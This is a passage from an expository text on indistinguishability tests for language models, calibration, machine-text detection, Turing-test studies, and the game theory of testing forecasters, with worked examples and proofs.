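Cao and Vempala consider tests that read a real document up to some point and then the next $k$ tokens, which are either the document's own or the model's continuation. The test gives the passage a score of 1 or 0. It might score 1, for example, if a verb fails to agree with its subject. For a real document $y$ of $n$ tokens, let $d_i(y)$ be the score of the real passage that starts at token $i$, and let $m_i(y)$ be the probability that the model's continuation from the same point scores 1. The advantage of the test is

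$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_i(y) - d_i(y)\big)\right].$$

If the model makes agreement errors in 11 percent of ten-token passages and people make them in 1 percent, the advantage is 0.1.

These tests are stricter than the online tests of single words, because the model has to continue from its own words for a while. For example, the imitator that writes nonsense after a misspelling has a 0.1 percent chance of misspelling each word. A test of the next word has an advantage of only 0.001 against it, while a test that looks for a misspelling anywhere in the next 100 words has an advantage of about 0.095.

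The earlier bound on such tests depends on the model's excess loss, which nobody can measure for human text. Cao and Vempala's main theorem instead compares the losses of two models, which a developer can measure.

### Turning a test into a better model

Suppose that a test has advantage $\alpha$ against a model $q$. The proof uses the test to build a better model. It divides the document into blocks of $k$ tokens and, within each block, makes every continuation that scores 1 a little less likely:

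$$q'(s \mid x) = \frac{q(s\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha d(x,s)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{s} q(s\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha d(x,s)} .$$

Here $x$ is the text before the block, $s$ is a possible continuation, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the factor $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.905, and the rate of agreement errors falls from 11 percent to about 10.1 percent.

The new model is closer to the real text in KL divergence. Over one block, the divergence falls by the average of $\ln(q'/q)$ on real text, which is $-\alpha d - \ln Z$. Let $m$ be the model's chance of scoring 1 in that block. Since $e^{-\alpha} \le 1-\alpha+\alpha^2/2$, it follows that $\ln Z \le -\alpha m + \alpha^2/2$, and so

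$$\text{reduction per block} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,(m-d)\big] - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} .$$

The average of $m-d$ over all starting points is $\alpha$, so the average reduction per block is at least $\alpha^2/2$. The blocks can be lined up with the document in $k$ ways, and at least one alignment gives a reduction no smaller than the average. With $n/k$ blocks, the total reduction is at least $\alpha^2 n/2k$. Cao and Vempala use the smaller figure $\alpha^2 n/4k$, so the loss per token falls by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. In the example, the true reduction is 0.0095 nats per block, nearly four times what their bound guarantees.

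A real network has to produce these new probabilities one token at a time. To choose the first token of a block, it must add up the probabilities of all the ways the block could continue, so it has to store its state at the start of the block while it runs through them. Copying the whole network to do this would double its size with every improvement. Cao and Vempala use recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward, and they copy only the nodes that hold this memory. The size then grows only with the square of the number of improvements.

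### Comparing two sizes

This argument is useful even if nobody finds the test. Suppose developers train the best possible network of one size, then the best possible network of a slightly larger size with just enough room for one improvement. If some test had an advantage of $\varepsilon$ against the smaller network, an improved version of that network would fit into the larger size, so the larger network's loss would be lower by at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$ per token. If the difference is smaller than that, no such test exists.

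For ten-token passages and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. A network that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats, and no network has a loss below 0, so at most about 43,000 steps from one size to the next can lower the loss by 0.00025 or more. The procedure picks its starting size at random from a list of ten times as many sizes. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the loss falls by less than the threshold in the first comparison, and the developers can stop and keep the smaller network. Otherwise, they go on to the next size.

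The theorem covers tests that a recurrent network of at most $\ell$ nodes can compute within a fixed time. With probability at least 0.9, training at only two sizes produces a model against which no such test of $k$ tokens has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The model's size is of order $k^2(\ell+k)/\varepsilon^4$, however long the documents are.

The proof doesn't assume that any network in the class matches the true distribution. It is also consistent with the result that log loss can select a model far from the best one in the class. Model B in the earlier example answered yes 54.5 percent of the time to questions that the person answered yes to half the time. A test of single answers has an advantage of only 0.045 against it, although a test of 500 answers can usually tell it from the person.

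### Where the theorem stops

Running time is the greatest obstacle to applying the theorem. Each improvement multiplies the time per token by a factor that grows like $k$ times the number of possible blocks. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, blocks of ten symbols and an advantage of 0.1, the networks in the comparison may take more than $10^{13{,}000}$ steps per token. Their size is far more practical, at about $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ nodes for tests of 1,000 nodes. Cao and Vempala think that such a running time is unavoidable for some texts, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, but that other kinds of text may allow faster ways to sum over the possible continuations.

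The theorem also needs the lowest loss at each size, whereas developers use gradient descent, which may not find the best network. If training leaves each network 0.01 nats above the best for its size, we can't conclude anything from a difference of 0.00025 between two networks. In the example with 50,000 tokens, neighbouring sizes on the list differ by less than 0.01 percent, but real families of models come in much larger steps. The Llama 3 models that Cao and Vempala mention have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A tiny fall in loss over such a step would be just as good evidence, since the larger network could represent anything that a network of intermediate size could. A large fall would leave the question open. The theorem also treats the loss as if it came from unlimited data, and Cao and Vempala leave the question of how much text is needed to future work.

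The most important limitation for an imitator is that the advantage is averaged over real documents. If one prefix in 10,000 is a question about the dose of a medicine, a model can get all of these questions wrong without giving any test an advantage above 0.0001. A user who asks such questions on purpose would see it fail every time. The theorem therefore does not cover prompts chosen by an adversary, whereas the online guarantees hold on any sequence as long as someone reveals the outcomes. The theorem also does not cover what the model writes more than $k$ tokens past a prefix from a real document.

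### Calibration as a by-product of low loss

Two years earlier, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, had used the same idea for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a predictor fails a multicalibration test that a network of $k$ nodes can compute. Correcting the predictor with that test, as in Dwork and colleagues' method, lowers the squared error, and the corrected predictor is itself a network with about $k$ more nodes. So if a network has the lowest loss for its size and still fails the test, the best slightly larger network must have a clearly lower loss. Since the squared error lies between 0 and 1, loss-minimizing networks can have a multicalibration error above $\sqrt{\alpha}$ at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $\sqrt{\alpha} = 0.05$, that is about 400,000 sizes, a small share of those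 between one million and a billion.

Developers can avoid the unlucky sizes by adding to the loss a small penalty for each node. However, the result requires networks larger than the tests. Among very simple predictors, such as logistic regression, the one with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall. Błasiok and colleagues warn that their theorem concerns what networks can represent, not what gradient descent finds, and that it does not guarantee that training automatically produces fairness.

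Later work has looked for practical versions. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles (2025)* corrects an existing predictor to achieve multicalibration, using a single loss minimisation over a set of decision trees. It is less clear whether such corrections are worthwhile, because they use data that could have gone into training. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration (2026)*, earlier experiments found that ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration on some benchmarks than holding back part of the data to correct for it explicitly.

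Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied whether language models are calibrated on whole answers. They tested base models, which were only pretrained to predict the next token, and instruct models, which were trained further to follow instructions. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model, grouped those that meant the same thing (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among questions with 70 percent confidence, the largest group is right 70 percent of the time.

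Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its log loss. For example, if it is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, making its most probable answers less likely on those questions would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement of this kind, which has been only partly proved. But a network has to shift its probabilities from the first token of an answer onwards, so it can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before answering, how often it will give each answer.

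They ran more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although it made up well under 100 percent of the samples. This fits the theory, since a model that still has to work out an answer cannot yet predict what it will say.

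In terms of outcome indistinguishability, the base models pass a class of tests based on the model's confidence and whether the answer is the one it gives the highest probability. These tests use the correct answers as the real outcomes, so passing them shows that the models' confidence matches how often they are correct, not that they answer as a particular person would.

### Detectors of machine text

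Programs that try to detect machine-written text are tests too. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, recall that the best possible detector compares a passage's probability under the model with its probability under the distribution of human text. If half of the passages are human, this detector is right with probability $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, its improvement over guessing is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/8}$. Nobody can compute a passage's probability under the human distribution, so practical detectors use its probability under a second language model instead, or the probabilities of slightly altered versions of the passage.

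By these formulas, such tests are demanding for long passages. If a model's excess loss is 0.0001 nats per token, the KL divergence over 500 tokens is 0.05, and no detector can be right more than 58 percent of the time. If the excess is 0.015 nats per token and the evidence builds up evenly, the best detector is right about 97 percent of the time. Yet the second model would also be excellent by log loss, because 0.015 nats is only about 1 percent of a typical loss of 1.2 nats.

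Real detectors reach such figures. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection (2025)* describes DivEye, a detector that uses the pattern of surprising and unsurprising words in a text. It was tested on 600 texts from different subject areas and eight versions of a model, including the base version and several tuned ones. After training on three quarters of the texts, DivEye was right on 97.33 percent of the remaining texts from the base model and on all of those from some tuned versions, a gap of only a few texts. The texts also came from different sampling settings, some of which make a model favour its more likely words. DivEye may therefore be partly detecting the sampling method rather than an error in the model's probabilities.

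An even simpler tool is a file compressor, which shortens repetitive text more. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used the compressor gzip, which has no built-in model of language. In their most controlled comparison, people and six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3.1) continued the same human-written openings. This setting, with passages of nearly 500 words, is close to that of Cao and Vempala's theorem. Across 1,000 documents of similar length from each side, the models' text was more compressible. After about 20 sentences, it became more and more compressible, while human text stayed level.

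They then trained a classifier on compression and a few measures of word variety and repetition. It told human from machine text with 93 percent accuracy, but the scores they report for each class imply that people wrote only about a sixth of the texts, so always guessing "machine" would have been right more than 80 percent of the time. On 9,279 Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites from Wikipedia, the accuracy was 85 percent.

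The last comparison used 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018 and 20,000 posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and reply to one another. The classifier was right 88 percent of the time, but compression alone separated the two groups much less well than in the other settings, and the machine posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones. The posts were short, so regularities had little room to build up. Topics also differ between the platforms, which may account for some of the classifier's accuracy. Of the three comparisons, only the one with shared openings isolates how models write, and it used models from 2024.

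People are much worse at detecting short machine-written texts. In *When Detection Fails (2025)*, volunteers judged whether tweets came from a person or a model, and were right 61.2 percent of the time. For a model further trained on human posts, they were right 53.9 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Judges who can ask questions

In a Turing test, the judge chooses the prompts, which neither the theorem nor the detectors allow. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person. The first experiments involved 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and used five-minute conversations. A replication with 205 new participants used 15-minute conversations. Some models received a persona prompt to behave like an introverted young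 person who knows internet slang. The numbers are from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

| System | Persona prompt | Length | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | | 5 minutes | 23% |
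| GPT-4o | | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | | 15 minutes | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges choose it as the human at least half the time, whereas outcome indistinguishability counts a difference in either direction against the machine. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person 73 percent of the time, so an auditor who reverses their verdicts identifies the machine 73 percent of the time. Without the prompt, judges identified the machine in 64 percent of games, so by this standard the prompt made GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish from people. LLaMa-3.1-405B with the prompt came closest to being indistinguishable.

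Judges could ask anything, but most made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, which is easy for a model trained on conversations. The students did slightly better than the other judges, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that they could draw on shared knowledge of their campus.

*Cultural Competence in Context (2026)* reports a similar test of a language model in Finnish. The researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, judges might be able to identify the machine up to two-thirds of the time, but the result doesn't show that they can. Their verdicts during the conversations were no better, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

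### Imitating one person instead of people in general

A model can pass a Turing test by imitating any person, but a model that imitates a demonstrator has to match that particular person. People who know the demonstrator can apply tests that strangers can't.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal version of Turing's game, in which a judge chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know and with an impersonator, then guesses which is which. The researchers built an imitator of one of their own group, using a language model that looked up relevant passages from ten years of private messages as it wrote. Its instructions covered the person's style, personality and life. Of 20 friends and colleagues, 13 picked the real person over the system. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend pretending to be the same person, and judges chose the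 system seven times.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. With 13 successes in 20 rounds, the judges' true success rate could be from about 43 to 82 percent, and the study covers one person. The rules also narrow the class of tests by having players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges won't ask about last year's birthday present. An imitator acting for the person in real life would have to handle such questions.

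Wellyanto and colleagues also describe two related studies. In the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances ranked possible replies to messages by how likely a particular person was to have sent them. Current methods failed when acquaintances judged the replies but did far better when strangers did, as one would expect if the models match people in general more closely than they match the individual. Further training on the person's messages captured everyday style better, while looking up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. In the other study, IMPersona, further training worked better than prompting.

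*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* compared people's survey answers with those of their "digital twins", which are language models given more than 500 of a person's earlier answers. Across 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's answers, so they account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no information about the individual.

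An earlier study of more than 1,000 people had seemed much more promising. It gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the share of their own answers that people repeat when asked again. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a twin that gets 68 percent right has a relative accuracy of 85 percent.

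The two findings are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If nine out of ten people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement is right 90 percent of the time without distinguishing between people. Like the constant forecast of rain, it passes tests that compare overall frequencies but fails tests of whether it can identify the people who disagreed.

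### Whether later tuning moves models away from people

The theorems about training all rely on log loss or a similar loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Developers of chatbots usually start with a base model trained with such a loss and then tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they still minimise log loss, but on examples of good answers. In preference tuning and reinforcement learning, they reward the model for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. These rewards push the model towards the highest-rated answers, whether or not its probabilities still match how often people say something.

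Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. As expected, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference tuning, which was clearly miscalibrated. Many of the instruct models they tested were overconfident.

Post-training also changes a model's writing style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs (2026)* compares base and tuned models that continued the same human-written openings. Human text shared the most wording with a collection of human writing, followed by text from the base models and then the tuned ones. Detectors flagged tuned text much more often than base text, and the difference was largest for the most accurate detectors. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors,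 GPTZero and Pangram, often classified text from base models as human but did not misclassify text from instruction-tuned models.

Text from a base model can still be told apart from human writing. DivEye, a detector trained on text from the same base model, identified nearly all of it. The commercial detectors seem to rely on features that tuning produces, so a base model passes their tests but not every efficient test.

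Some of the evidence points the other way. Hadad and colleagues found that instruction tuning brought the Llama models closer to human text on their measures of compression and repetition, although a gap remained. In the tweet experiment, extra training on human posts cut the accuracy of a purpose-built detector by nearly 30 percentage points. GPT-4.5 won most of its games with a persona prompt and lost most of them without one, which suggests that tuned models can still produce casual human conversation but don't do so by default.

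The effect of tuning therefore depends on its objective. Training with log loss on human writing keeps a model within the scope of the theorems and, in these experiments, made its text harder to tell from human text. Training on rewards removes the reason to expect calibration and tends to leave a recognisable style. An imitator built from a chatbot therefore starts from a model that has already moved away from the human distribution. A persona prompt can hide this better from a stranger in a short conversation than from a detector or a friend.

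## What does passing the tests prove, and what can a user rely on?

People may look at a forecaster's record to learn whether the forecaster understands the weather, or only to decide whether to act on the forecasts. A good record on a known list of tests is poor evidence of understanding, but it can still be a good reason to act.

### Exams that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Economists who study what passing a test proves consider a rule that takes the whole record of forecasts and outcomes and returns pass or fail. They call this rule a test, but "exam" is clearer here because the rule gives a verdict instead of a score to compare. A true expert announces the real chance of rain every day. An exam is fair if every true expert passes it with high probability, say 95 percent, whatever the real chances are.

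Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any fair exam on every possible sequence. The proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's proof for calibration does. Suppose that the exam lasts $T$ days and that the forecaster plays against Nature, winning if he passes. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, the forecaster could work out the real chance of rain each day and announce it. He would then be a true expert and pass with a probability of at least 95 percent. Let $F(\zeta,\mu)$ be the probability of passing when the forecaster draws his method at random from $\zeta$ and Nature follows $\mu$. Then

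$$\sup_{\zeta}\,\min_{\mu}\,F(\zeta,\mu)\;=\;\min_{\mu}\,\sup_{\zeta}\,F(\zeta,\mu)\;\ge\;0.95 .$$

The forecaster has a random strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95 percent as he likes, even if he must choose first and Nature then picks the worst sequence for him.

Like Hart's proof, this one does not supply the strategy, but for some tests the strategy is obvious. Suppose a tester compares each forecaster with a rival and fails anyone who gave the observed sequence of weather less than a twentieth of the probability the rival gave it. A true expert fails less than 5 percent of the time, because the real probabilities of the sequences on which the expert fails add up to less than a twentieth of the rival's probabilities for them, which total at most 1. An ignorant forecaster who knows the rival's forecasts can copy them and always pass.

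Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a harder version where the rival is the forecaster's own method with every forecast moved by a fixed amount, up if it was at most 50 percent and down if it was higher. Copying the rival is useless because the rival moves too, but a random strategy for passing still exists. They extend the theorem to exams without a fixed length, in which the forecaster may fail at any time. They also describe the consequence for a client who pays 10 euros for the forecasts and charges a fine of 100 euros for failing the exam. A true expert accepts these terms because the expected fine is at most 5 euros. An ignorant forecaster accepts too, because he can keep his expected fine practically as low.

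Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, showed that even an infinite record does not help. The result covers all Borel exams, a class that includes practically any exam one could write down, and it still holds when the exam requires forecasts several days ahead. Shmaya found exceptions, but they are impractical. One requires a daily forecast of the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days, which no finite record can settle.

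The forecaster needs to know the test, or at least the probability that the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy passes every fair test, so a tester can gain something by keeping the test secret.

Dwork and colleagues trace the result to the demand that every possible true expert should pass. An ignorant forecaster then only has to do as well as the true expert most likely to fail. Their test comparing survival in two groups of patients is not a fair exam, because a true expert could fail it in a world where everyone in one group survives and everyone in the other dies. It can still expose a forecaster, for example one whose simulated survival rates differ by only 5 percentage points between the groups when the real rates differ by 20.

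### Ways to catch an ignorant forecaster

A tester who knows a lot about the weather can do better. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 90 percent every day or 10 percent every day, and the forecaster must name one of them at the start. After ten days, the tester passes "90 percent" if it rained on more than half of them and "10 percent" if it rained on fewer. An expert who knows the true chance passes more than 99 percent of the time, but someone who has to guess passes only about half the time in the worst case. The minimax argument fails here because Nature may toss a coin to choose between the two kinds of weather, and the forecaster is not allowed to answer with that mixture.

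Weaker knowledge of the weather may not be enough to expose an ignorant forecaster. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) assumes that the order of wet and dry days carries no information, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. An ignorant forecaster can still pass any fair exam that uses a finite record. With an infinite record, there is an exam that no ignorant strategy can be sure of passing, even though Laplace's rule, which needs no knowledge of the coin, produces forecasts that get closer and closer to the true expert's. If the weather can follow any process, no method's forecasts always approach the truth, but for each Borel exam some method passes. So neither passing an exam nor forecasting close to the truth implies the other.

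Another way is to demand a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, Dekel and Feinberg (2006) showed that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing some fair tests of this kind. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) gives an explicit test that does not need that assumption.

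In a simplified version of the test, the tester reads the theory and picks a number of days $t$ such that, according to the theory, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first $t$ days are all dry and it rains at some point afterwards. If the theory gives rain a 50 percent chance every day, $t$ can be 10, because $(1/2)^{10}$ is 1/1,024. The theory fails if this event happens, so a true theory fails with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. An ignorant forecaster may draw a theory at random, but every theory he might draw has a finite $t$, so some number of days $T$ is at least as large as $t$ for 99 percent of his draws. If the first $T$ days are dry and it rains later, he fails with a probability of at least 99 percent.

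This exam does not work with daily forecasts alone. To find $t$, the tester needs to know what the forecaster would have said if the dry spell had gone on forever. A forecasting program that the tester can run provides this, since it gives a forecast after any history.

But failure may come very late. In the example, the forecaster can choose theories for which $t$ is longer than any client will wait. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that for any fair exam and any number of days fixed in advance, a strategic forecaster can avoid failing for that long. They do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail their exam, or that a passing theory is close to the truth.

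A tester can also compare several forecasters. If one forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain and another 30 percent on the same days, at most one of them can be calibrated on those days. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, divide the scale into equal intervals, group days by the combination of intervals that the forecasters announce, and check each forecaster's calibration within each group. A true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster who competes with a true expert can pass only if, from some day on, their forecasts always fall in the same or neighbouring intervals. Whatever his strategy, he is certain to fail except under a set of real processes that is small in a topological sense. A set that is small in this sense need not have a low probability, as Sandroni and Shmaya acknowledge about their own result.

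*Comparative testing of experts* (2008) explains why a rival makes such a difference. If Nature tosses a coin to set the chance of rain at 90 or 10 percent, a lone forecaster who says 50 percent on the first day is right, because that is the average of the two. If a rival knows how the coin landed and says 90 or 10 percent, a forecast of 50 percent is no longer good enough.

This method relies on one of the forecasters being a true expert. Feinberg and Stewart also give a stricter test for when neither is. It prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing on most sequences, again in the topological sense, but it fails some true experts. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) gives a test for a single forecaster that uses only daily forecasts. No ignorant strategy is sure to pass it, but it too fails true experts, though only under a topologically small set of processes.

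### Exams that only a powerful computer could fool

The theorems place no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows how much he may need. In its test, the record of wet and dry days encodes a number in bits, followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, he fails if, once the number was known, his forecasts gave that list a probability below 5 percent. A true expert fails less than 5 percent of the time, because each number has only one correct list. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 5 percent. Anyone could then factor a number about 95 percent of the time by drawing about 60 lists from his forecasts and checking each one.

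A more elaborate exam treats the record as a dialogue in which a prover answers random questions from a checker. A forecaster who can fool it can also solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Marking either exam takes time proportional to the length of the record. Fast online algorithms can still pass large classes of tests, because those tests add up a score from each round, while these exams multiply many forecasts together.

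Fortnow and Vohra conclude that the impossibility theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. They concede that their proofs need Nature to produce complicated sequences, but documents like Cao and Vempala's, which give a product of two large primes and then its factors, would be enough. An honest forecaster with an ordinary computer would also fail on these documents, even if she knew exactly how Nature produced them. A forecaster can therefore fail the test because of limited computing power as well as ignorance.

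### Correcting an expert without losing sharpness

Forecasters show expertise by how well they separate wet days from dry ones, which the refinement part of the Brier score measures. A fair exam can't set a demanding pass mark for the Brier score, because even a true expert scores 0.25 when every day has a 50% chance of rain. Clients can still compare the scores of forecasters who worked on the same days.

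A forecaster can distinguish wet days from dry ones but give the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates between rain and sun, and a forecaster who says 75 percent before every wet day and 25 percent before every dry one. The refinement score is a perfect 0, but the calibration score is 0.0625. These forecasts can be easily calibrated in hindsight by replacing 75 with 100 and 25 with 0. Foster and Hart show how to do this as the days go by, which they call "calibeating". Their method replaces each forecast with how often it has rained on earlier days with the same forecast. In the example, the corrected forecasts are perfect from the third day on.

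The method works for any weather because the average settles quickly. Consider the $n$ days on which the forecaster gave some number, let $a_s$ be the outcome on the $s$-th of these days, and let $\bar a_s$ be the average of the first $s$ outcomes. The usual formula for updating a variance gives

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}(a_s-\bar a_n)^2=\sum_{s=2}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)(a_s-\bar a_{s-1})^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error after the best correction in hindsight. The corrected forecasts have a squared error of $(a_s-\bar a_{s-1})^2$ on day $s$, so their total exceeds the left side by at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n \le 1+\ln n$. If a forecaster uses ten different numbers equally often over a million days, the extra error is at most 125 in total, or about 0.0001 a day.

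The corrected forecasts may be slightly miscalibrated. Foster and Hart also give a randomised version whose forecasts are calibrated and at least as well refined as the original ones. They can also improve on several forecasters at once. These methods require no knowledge of meteorology, because the sorting of days comes from the expert. A good Brier score is therefore not evidence of expertise if the forecaster saw someone else's forecasts first.

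### What calibration guarantees to someone who acts

A person who only wants to act on forecasts doesn't need to know whether the forecaster is an expert. Suppose a user chooses among several actions, where action $a$ has payoff $u(a,1)$ if it rains and $u(a,0)$ if it stays dry, both between 0 and 1. The user treats the forecast $p$ as the true chance of rain and takes the action $a^*$ with the highest expected payoff. Let $r$ be any other rule for choosing an action from the forecast alone, and let $\varepsilon$ be the calibration error divided by the number of rounds. Then the user's average payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of $r$.

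To prove this, take the $n$ days with forecast $p$, and suppose it rained on $m$ of them. The total payoff of an action $a$ on those days is

$$m\,u(a,1)+(n-m)\,u(a,0)=n\big[p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0)\big]+(m-pn)\big[u(a,1)-u(a,0)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the payoff one would expect from the forecast. The second is between $-|m-pn|$ and $|m-pn|$, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

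$$\begin{aligned}\text{actual}(a^*)&\ge \text{expected}(a^*)-|m-pn|\\ &\ge \text{expected}(r)-|m-pn|\\ &\ge \text{actual}(r)-2\,|m-pn| .\end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because $a^*$ has the highest expected payoff. Summing over all forecasts $p$ and dividing by the number of rounds gives the result.

The umbrella vendor breaks even at a 60 percent chance of rain. On the ten-day record, he therefore opens only on the three days with a forecast of 80 percent and earns 20 euros. The best rule based on the same forecasts would also open on the two days with a forecast of 50 percent, which were both wet, and earn 100 euros. The vendor earns on average 8 euros a day less than that rule. His payoffs span 100 euros, from $-60$ to 40, and the average calibration error is 0.14, so the theorem bounds the shortfall at 28 euros a day.

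The proof uses only the record, so it holds whatever produced the weather and however little the forecaster knew. Foster's pencil-and-paper method guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 0.015 per round over a million rounds. A user who follows its forecasts does at most 0.03 worse, on average, than one who applies any other rule to them. Smooth measures of calibration do not give this guarantee to a user who switches abruptly between actions.

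### Users who know more than the forecast

The theorem compares the user only with rules based on the forecast. A vendor who follows the constant forecast of 50 percent does as well as anyone can using only that forecast, but he misses the 100 euros he could have earned by opening whenever the pressure was falling.

The same proof covers this rule if we group the days by pressure as well as by forecast. The calibration error must then be small within each pressure group, as in multicalibration. The constant forecast is off by 1.5 wet days in each group, or 0.3 per day overall, so the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. With the barometer rule's forecasts of 80 and 20 percent, the error is 0 in both groups, and the vendor loses nothing by ignoring his barometer.

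A user who only wants low swap regret needs less than full calibration. Swap regret is the most he could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by opening on every day when he stayed closed. Such a replacement is itself a rule based on the forecast, so the theorem limits average swap regret to $2\varepsilon$. The proof still works if we group days by the user's action instead of by the exact forecast. Forecasts that are right on average within each of these groups are decision calibrated for that user.

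Decision calibration is much easier to achieve. With 100 possible forecasts over a million rounds, Hart's bound on the random error is 5,000. With two groups, one for each action, the same formula gives about 700. But the guarantee is weaker. On the ten-day record the vendor has no swap regret, since opening on all seven days when he stayed closed would have lost him 120 euros. He still missed out on 80 euros by treating forecasts of 50 percent like forecasts of 20 percent.

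### One forecast for two clinics

Decision calibration depends on one user's payoffs, but many users may rely on the same forecasts. Suppose a program predicts whether patients have a bacterial infection, and two clinics use its forecasts to decide who gets antibiotics. Both count an untreated infection as a loss of 1. Clinic A counts a needless course of antibiotics as a loss of 0.25, so it treats patients whose chance of infection is above 20 percent. Clinic B is in an area with many resistant bacteria, so it counts a needless course as a loss of 0.5 and treats patients above 33 percent. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 patients.

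| Patients | Number | Forecast | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, no chills | 500 | 10% | 10 |
| Group 1, chills | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| Group 2 | 400 | 30% | 120 |

The program is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 600 patients with a 10 percent forecast are infected, as are 120 of the 400 with a 30 percent forecast. Clinic A treats the patients with a 30 percent forecast and loses 130, of which 70 is for needless courses and 60 for untreated infections. Clinic B treats nobody and loses 180. Neither can do better using the forecasts alone. But if they also treated the patients with chills, clinic A's loss would fall to 92.5 and clinic B's to 155.

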